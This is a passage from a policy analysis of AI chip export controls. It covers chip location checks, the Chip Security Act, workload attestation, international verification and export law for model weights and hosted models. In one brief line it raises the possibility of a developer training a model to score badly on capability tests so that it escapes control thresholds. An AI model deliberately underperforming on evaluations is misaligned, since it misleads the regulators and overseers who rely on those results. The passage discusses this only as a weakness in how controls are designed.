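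Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia has also said it is developing location checks based on reply times, reportedly for its Blackwell chips first. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The software can track chips for US government audits, so its data could become the largest record of chip locations yet, though Nvidia would hold it.

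No public results seem to show how well these systems perform against a dishonest owner or how often they raise false alarms. If a system covered a million chips and 0.1% failed to respond each day for innocent reasons, BIS would have 1,000 false alarms a day to sort through.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of verification for AI chips sent abroad. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The fullest recent text is Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican behind the House bill, offered in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. Under this text, the Commerce Department could accept any of four kinds of "chip security mechanism":

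- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of them or another organisation the department trusts
- pings from a trusted landmark server
- any other method that gives the department significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), had only a general definition covering software, firmware, hardware and physical security. Commerce could carry out the June version without any electronic tracking, although people often describe the act as a chip-tracking law.

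If the president signed that text on 31 December 2026, the deadlines would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed rules | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required | 1 year | End of December 2027 |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | 2 years | End of December 2028 |
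| Any requirement to adopt stronger mechanisms | 2 years after the review | End of December 2030 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the May 2025 version allowed 180 days for the basic requirement instead of a year. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which gives an owner time to hide a problem, for example by borrowing chips from another site to replace missing ones.

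The June text is also weaker than the one the committee passed in March, which required the final rule to make companies tell BIS when a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip was still in an allowed country. Under the June text, the rule "may" include that duty but doesn't have to. Without it, a chip could stop responding and BIS might never find out.

A central record of each chip's location and user is optional too. The requirements would apply when a company exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so they wouldn't cover chips already installed abroad unless a company later re-exported or transferred them. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions were met. The text doesn't direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to chips, but it doesn't forbid them.

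### Industry's objection and Foster's account

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March (SIA, 2026). It said it couldn't support blanket mandates for on-chip mechanisms that were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", and warned that rushing them could undermine trust in American chips.

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's view. In November he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund has separately quoted Nvidia as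 saying software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop".

The trade group and Foster could both be right. Nvidia can probably build a ping-based location check, since prototypes exist, but nobody has shown that one works on a million chips whose owners may be trying to cheat. CAIS Action Fund replies that the industry can't demand proof at global scale while opposing deployment. CSET suggests a trial period in which each company uses the method it prefers before BIS decides what to require, which would largely solve this problem. The trade group's objection is also weaker against the June text, because counting chips in a warehouse is neither new nor an on-chip mechanism.

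The argument that location checks would make buyers distrust American chips is harder to dismiss. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and foreign governments may distrust them even if a ping reveals only a rough location. If those governments bought from Huawei instead, the United States would have no record of their chips.

According to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026), congressional leaders moved in July 2026 to put the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills into the defence bill, and Beijing called the curbs a threat to global supply chains. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report on 3 December that Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair, had backed them for the first time. Faisal describes his approval as the last one the three bills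 needed to be included in the package. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, and on 7 December IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was urging the Senate to do so without delay. The final wording may differ from the June text.

Foster plans to introduce a much stricter bill in 2027, under which a chip would need a valid licence before it could connect and run. This would stop a diverted chip from working rather than just report it missing.

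### Who is using the chip, and for what

A ping can help locate a chip in Johor, but it can't show whether a Malaysian university or ByteDance is using it. Identifying the user requires the identity and ownership checks that data centres are expected to make under the November rule. To find out what the chip is used for, a verifier also needs records of the workloads it runs.

The simplest record is a total. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers calculate how much computing each large customer has used:

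Operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Suppose a customer rents 1,000 H100s for 90 days. If each chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second and runs at 40% utilisation, the total is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the provider knows only that utilisation was between 20% and 60%, the total could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4.6 × 10²⁴. The calculation doesn't separate training from inference, and a customer can stay below a limit by renting from several providers unless the providers share data.

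Workload attestation would provide much better evidence of what chips are used for. Advanced AI chips can already use a built-in key to prove their identity. Similarly, a chip could sign a short fingerprint of the program it ran, which a checker could then compare with the program the customer had declared.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check a whole training run. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep enough information to show how training produced them. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run and see whether the weights came out nearly the same. Small differences are normal because chips can round numbers in a different order.

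Checking a training run by random sampling uses the same statistics as counting chips. If a developer had falsified 5% of a 90-day run, rerunning 60 random one-minute stretches would find a false one about 95% of the time. That would take an hour on the original number of chips, or about 0.05% of the run's computing. Confidentiality is the harder problem, because inspectors need the training data and the weights, the developer's most valuable secrets. They would probably have to work in a secure facility that neither side could tamper with.

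These records cover only chips in the scheme. A developer could provide flawless records for 10,000 registered chips while training another model on 5,000 that inspectors don't know about.

### Verifying an international agreement

Export controls let the United States set conditions on chips that depend on its technology. An agreement between rivals would also have to cover chips that each side makes for itself. In ChinaTalk's estimate, about a third of China's computing power comes from chips made by Chinese companies. Those chips have no Nvidia key and would not be listed in an American registry.

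*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can study satellite images, energy use and customs data without another state's consent, but it needs that consent to inspect data centres and chip factories. Other methods need chips with special hardware that reports their location or activity. The methods that need no consent are available soonest, but they are better at finding a large data centre than at showing what it does.

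Shavit's scheme would show far more but relies heavily on the chips' own software. China would hardly trust Nvidia's software, or the United States Huawei's. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer had a 50% chance of catching a violation and their failures were independent, the six together would catch it 98% of the time. However, the paper cautions that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

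These methods borrow from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses cameras in tamper-indicating cases to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq used remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In its worst failure, the IAEA concentrated on the sites that Iraq had declared in the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme. It later began using a much wider range of information about each country as a whole. Inspectors who visit only the addresses in a chip registry could likewise miss chips kept elsewhere.

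The analogy between AI chips and enriched uranium works best for production. Few factories can make the most advanced chips, just as few plants can enrich uranium, so inspectors could count the output at the source. The analogy is weaker once the chips leave the factory. Enriched uranium leaves traces that inspectors can pick up with a cloth long after someone has moved it, while a server leaves nothing comparable. Inspectors can detect a large data centre by its heat and power use, but not two servers in an office. Most AI chips also do ordinary commercial work, so finding thousands of them in a building isn't suspicious in itself.

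The comparison with nuclear material fails completely for model weights, because weights can be copied. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, and the IAEA then checked the country's production records against the uranium it still had. Inspectors have no similar total to check the known copies of a model's weights against.

If a treaty banned a particular model after its weights had spread, a ministry could keep a hidden copy on a portable drive and run it on two unregistered servers. Pings could still confirm that every registered chip was in the right country, and attested records could show that none of them had run the model since the ban. Inspectors could also have watched the ministry delete another copy.

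## Export-control law for weights and hosted models

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread, so a legal control has to apply before the weights leave the developer. The United States issued such a control in January 2025, never enforced it, and removed it in November 2026. US export rules have mostly treated access to a hosted model as a service rather than the transfer of an item.

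### When a model counts as an export

BIS's regulations apply to "items", which can be goods, software or technology. Technology means information, such as a blueprint, for developing, making or using something. Emailing a file of weights from Boston to Berlin is therefore an export. Sensitive items have an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS created ECCN 4E091 for certain weights, with the 4 standing for computers and the E for technology. Items that have no ECCN can usually go abroad without a licence, except to embargoed countries, sanctioned buyers and weapons programmes.

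Most published software and technology falls outside the regulations. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, unclassified material counts as published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. A developer who emails weights to one company in Nairobi has exported an item, but would not have done so by posting the same file publicly.

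An open-weight model doesn't automatically meet this definition. If the developer approves each download, or its licence forbids users to pass on copies, BIS could argue that the weights aren't published.

The exclusion also has exceptions, so files that let a machine make a gun and some published encryption software are still controlled. BIS could try to add weights to these exceptions, but developers would probably sue. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. Weights are harder to defend as speech because nobody writes or reads them as text, and whether they are protected remains unsettled.

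### What 4E091 covered

The AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), included a control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS chose training compute as a rough proxy for what a model can do, and left out models below that threshold because foreign developers already had comparable ones.

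Exporters needed a licence for every destination, but a broad exception covered companies from the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could hold the weights almost anywhere outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries if they met security requirements. BIS would normally have refused licence applications for companies from other countries.

The rule also covered models trained abroad. If a Malaysian laboratory had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips, American export law would have applied to the model's weights because it applied to the chips.

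Published weights were exempt, and so were altered versions of them, up to a limit on the extra training. A closed model was also exempt if it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published one. The threshold was therefore:

Threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and N

N is the number of operations needed to train a model that matches the best published model on a range of benchmarks. Each time Moonshot published a stronger model, N could have risen and exempted more American closed models from the control. BIS intended this because it saw no reason for an adversary to steal a model worse than one it could download.

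N would have been hard to calculate because it depends on the developer's methods. Suppose Moonshot needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train the best open model, but an American laboratory could match it with 10²⁶. The laboratory could export a much better model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, without a licence if N were Moonshot's figure, but would need a licence if N were its own. Developers could classify their own models or ask BIS to classify them, and the government planned to publish guidance.

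### Twenty-two months on the books

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. The head of BIS told enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime (Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*).

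The text formally stayed in force, so companies had to judge how much of it they could safely disregard, as Pillsbury describes. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the press release announcing the change was itself a rule. BIS sent a new rule to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The November rule on remote access finally removed 4E091 and most of the rest of the text, Morrison Foerster reports.

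Closed weights are still an item under American export-control law. They have no entry of their own on the control list, so most probably count as ordinary unlisted technology, which a developer can usually send abroad without telling the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

### The records that never began

BIS never began collecting the records that its licensing rule would have produced. Licence applications would have identified the foreign recipients of the largest closed models. Officials would have learned from classification requests how much computing went into a model and how well it performed. But companies using the exception for allies wouldn't have had to report transfers of weights, so BIS would have missed probably the most common transfers. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train suggests that many leading models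 would also have been exempt.

The rule would have produced much better records of chips. For most countries outside the allied group, BIS would normally have licensed no more than 790 million TPP each, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027. BIS planned to publish how much of these limits countries had used. Anyone could then have looked up the computing power licensed for a country such as Kenya or Peru, instead of estimating it from customs values. The figures would still have left out smuggled chips and those imported under the rule's exceptions.

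The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required approved data-centre companies to report on their chips twice a year, site by site. The reports would have covered chips bought, installed, moved, lost and resold, among other details, according to the copy of the rule in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). Companies approved for a single country would have had to list their customers as well.

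Another condition, which would have helped against theft, required companies storing controlled weights abroad to monitor how fast data left every system with access to them. If someone could copy the weights through a system within six months, the company had to restrict that system to a narrow, well-secured API. Copying a file the size of Kimi K3 in six months takes about 100 kilobytes a second, half the rate of a video call.

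BIS kept a separate exception for companies that make or store AI hardware. As written in 2025, it requires them to count the chips entering and leaving each site at least every six months. That record could help trace diverted chips, but it doesn't cover weights.

### Selling answers and renting chips

A company doesn't generally need a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell a foreign customer answers from a model on an American server, because the customer uses the software without receiving a copy. BIS concluded in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that a foreigner who runs a program on an American server has not caused an export of software, but that there may be an export of technology.

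If a manufacturer trained a hosted model on secret designs for a controlled jet engine, an answer that revealed those designs to an engineer in another country could be an illegal export, but an answer based on a public textbook would not be.

Renting chips is legally different because the customer brings its own software. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded that cloud computing falls outside the regulations and that providers don't have to ask about a customer's nationality. This may help explain why so few providers have good records of nationality. A provider still needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, and Treasury sanctions can also apply.

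The opinion also leaves a gap for newly trained weights. If a foreign customer trains a model in Virginia and downloads the result, the cloud provider normally isn't the exporter, because the customer gets the benefit. But the regulations define an exporter as someone in the United States, so the customer isn't one either. As part of its 4E091 control, the Diffusion Rule tried to close this gap for the largest models by warning cloud companies to ask whether customers planned to take the weights abroad.

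| Transaction | Usual position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A French company sends requests to a model in Virginia | No BIS licence |
| A Chinese company's subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | No BIS licence |
| The same subsidiary rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia | Supplier or data centre needs a licence |
| A developer sends closed weights to a customer in Brazil | Usually no licence |
| A developer posts weights for anyone to download | Outside the regulations |

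The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the November rule narrows the old position on hosting but does not entirely overturn it. If the rule covers a Chinese customer's heavy use of a hosted model, its threshold would be about 15 billion tokens a day, based on Corvino's rate for 760 H100s.

*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, after officials reportedly found ways around the safeguards. The order forced Anthropic to shut the models down. If a provider can't tell foreign users from Americans using VPNs, shutting a model down may be its only sure way to comply.

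BIS can require a licence from one company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2022, but that wouldn't settle what the company exports when a foreigner only reads a model's answers. Whatever the order's legal basis, a provider with a very capable new model can't safely rely on the old opinions alone. Anthropic has since released newer Fable models to the public.

### European, British and Chinese law

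Under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, making software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU counts as an export. Like the American rules, the regulation does not cover material in the public domain. Its control list, as updated in 2025, has no entry for model weights, so a French developer can normally send them to Kenya without a licence. Governments can still require a licence in some cases, such as when an unlisted item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

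The words "making available" could arguably cover a hosted model, but the customer receives only the outputs. The regulation doesn't settle the point, and national authorities, which issue the licences, could disagree.

Unlike export controls, the EU's AI Act covers models offered in Europe, wherever they come from. Developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ training operations. They must do so even if they publish the weights. The notices could give Europe a useful list of large models, but they don't show who uses the models.

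British export rules grew out of the EU's and also cover electronic transfers. The Export Control Act 2002 gives publication unusually strong protection. Ministers may restrict people from making information public, or from sharing it in ordinary scientific research, only as far as necessary. A minister who wanted to stop a developer from publishing weights would therefore have to justify the restriction under the act. The main British rules don't mention hosted models.

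China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers services and technical data as well as goods. A separate catalogue lists technologies that can be exported only with permission or not at all. In 2020 the government added technology for personalised recommendations, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. The catalogue describes technologies by function, with no threshold like 10²⁶ training operations, so officials have more discretion over whether it covers a model.

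China's export-control law has no general exclusion for published technology, so Beijing could probably restrict future releases of model weights more easily than Washington could. Moonshot and Alibaba have published their weights despite this. China's main rules on generative AI services, from 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't provide a count of a Chinese model's foreign users.

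### What an enforceable control would need

Each form of access needs a different control:

| | Item to define | Who can observe the transfer | What weakens the threshold | Help needed from other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights | A file above a set capability or training size | Developer and data-centre operator | Better training methods | Those where developers or servers are |
| Open weights | The same file, before publication | Developer, then the download site for the first copy | Better models published elsewhere | Every state with a capable developer |
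| Hosted model | One customer's use over a period | Provider, and sometimes a reseller | More capability per token | Those where resellers and parent companies are |

Closed weights come closest to meeting these conditions, because few developers have leading models, and those developers know where they have sent the files and already guard them closely. The main problem is how to define the threshold above which a model is controlled. A threshold based on test results would follow capability better than one based on the number of operations used in training, but a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests.

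Open weights do not meet the last condition. If the United States stopped its own developers from publishing weights, governments could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is better than any American open model.

For hosted models, a threshold copied from chip rentals would be far too high. Alibaba's distillation campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day. At 2,000 tokens each, that is about 3.3 billion tokens a day, less than a quarter of the 15 billion that 760 H100s could process. A threshold low enough to catch Alibaba would also catch many ordinary software companies, so high volume could only be a reason for a provider to check a customer. The provider would also have to link accounts first, because Alibaba spread its requests over thousands of them.

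### Reporting instead of licensing

Governments could ask for information without requiring permission for each transfer. Providers could report each quarter how many tokens each of their main models processed for customers in each country. This would supply the missing national figures for API use, and most providers already have the data. Providers should give separate totals for the billing country, the country of the network address and the parent company's country, because these may differ. The gap between Singapore's totals, for example, would show how much of its apparent use belongs to companies from elsewhere.

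Such reports would still count Moonshot's relayed requests under Singapore or Japan until someone uncovered the accounts. Providers could tackle that problem more directly by sharing data on fraudulent accounts. They could compare scrambled versions of payment details and network addresses, so that each learns about a match without seeing the others' full customer lists.

Sharing would also spread mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of ten million accounts belong to distillers, and providers using the shared data flag 95% of those and 0.1% of the rest. They would flag 950 distiller accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones. A match should therefore lead to an identity check and a chance to appeal, since an automatic ban could shut an innocent company out of every major model.

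Developers could also give notice before they release weights, describing the model's size, training compute and safety tests. With a month's warning, officials could test the model, and software companies could fix the flaws it can exploit. The notice wouldn't show where copies of the weights went. A US-only requirement wouldn't cover Moonshot or Z.ai, and it would put American open models even further behind theirs.

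The most promising way to publish national figures is through a neutral body that collects confidential data. In banking, central banks gather data on their banks' foreign lending, and the Bank for International Settlements publishes the combined totals. A similar body for AI could collect token counts by country from each provider and publish only the totals.

Those totals could still reveal a provider's volume in a small market. If two providers serve Kenya and the published total is 100 billion tokens, a provider that knows it supplied 60 billion can work out that its rival supplied 40 billion. The body would have to combine the figures for small countries, or withhold a figure unless several providers of similar size contributed. It would also need Chinese members. Without data from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, a country that switched from Claude to a hosted Chinese model would seem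 to have stopped using AI.

### How far to go

The best argument for licensing closed weights is that a single mistaken transfer can be irreversible. Someone with the weights can remove safeguards, run the model without a provider watching, and make more copies. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the example of a terrorist group that gains lasting access to everything a model can do. Few companies hold such weights, so requiring a licence, or at least a report, for each transfer would affect little ordinary business.

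The same argument is weaker for models that are only slightly better than free downloads such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Diffusion Rule's logic justifies controls only on the newest closed models and on models that laboratories haven't released.

The case against restrictions is much stronger for open weights. When BIS exempted them, it cited the benefits to independent safety researchers, people building defences against AI attacks, and small companies such as makers of translation software. It said its judgement of the benefits and risks held "for now", and promised to keep monitoring the risks. A model that gave ordinary users serious help with a biological weapon could change that judgement. Even then, an American ban would do little if a Chinese developer had published an equally capable model.

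Privacy is the main objection to reporting on hosted models. National totals reveal almost nothing about individuals, but a government file on large customers could expose a company's plans, and officials might later ask for the content of their requests. A law could limit reports to customers' names, owners and usage volumes, and require a court order for anything more.

If hosted models required licences, American companies would lose foreign customers, who have already seen from the June order that the US government can cut them off. Some would move to Chinese providers or run open weights themselves, and the US government could then no longer ask American companies about those customers' accounts or order the accounts closed.
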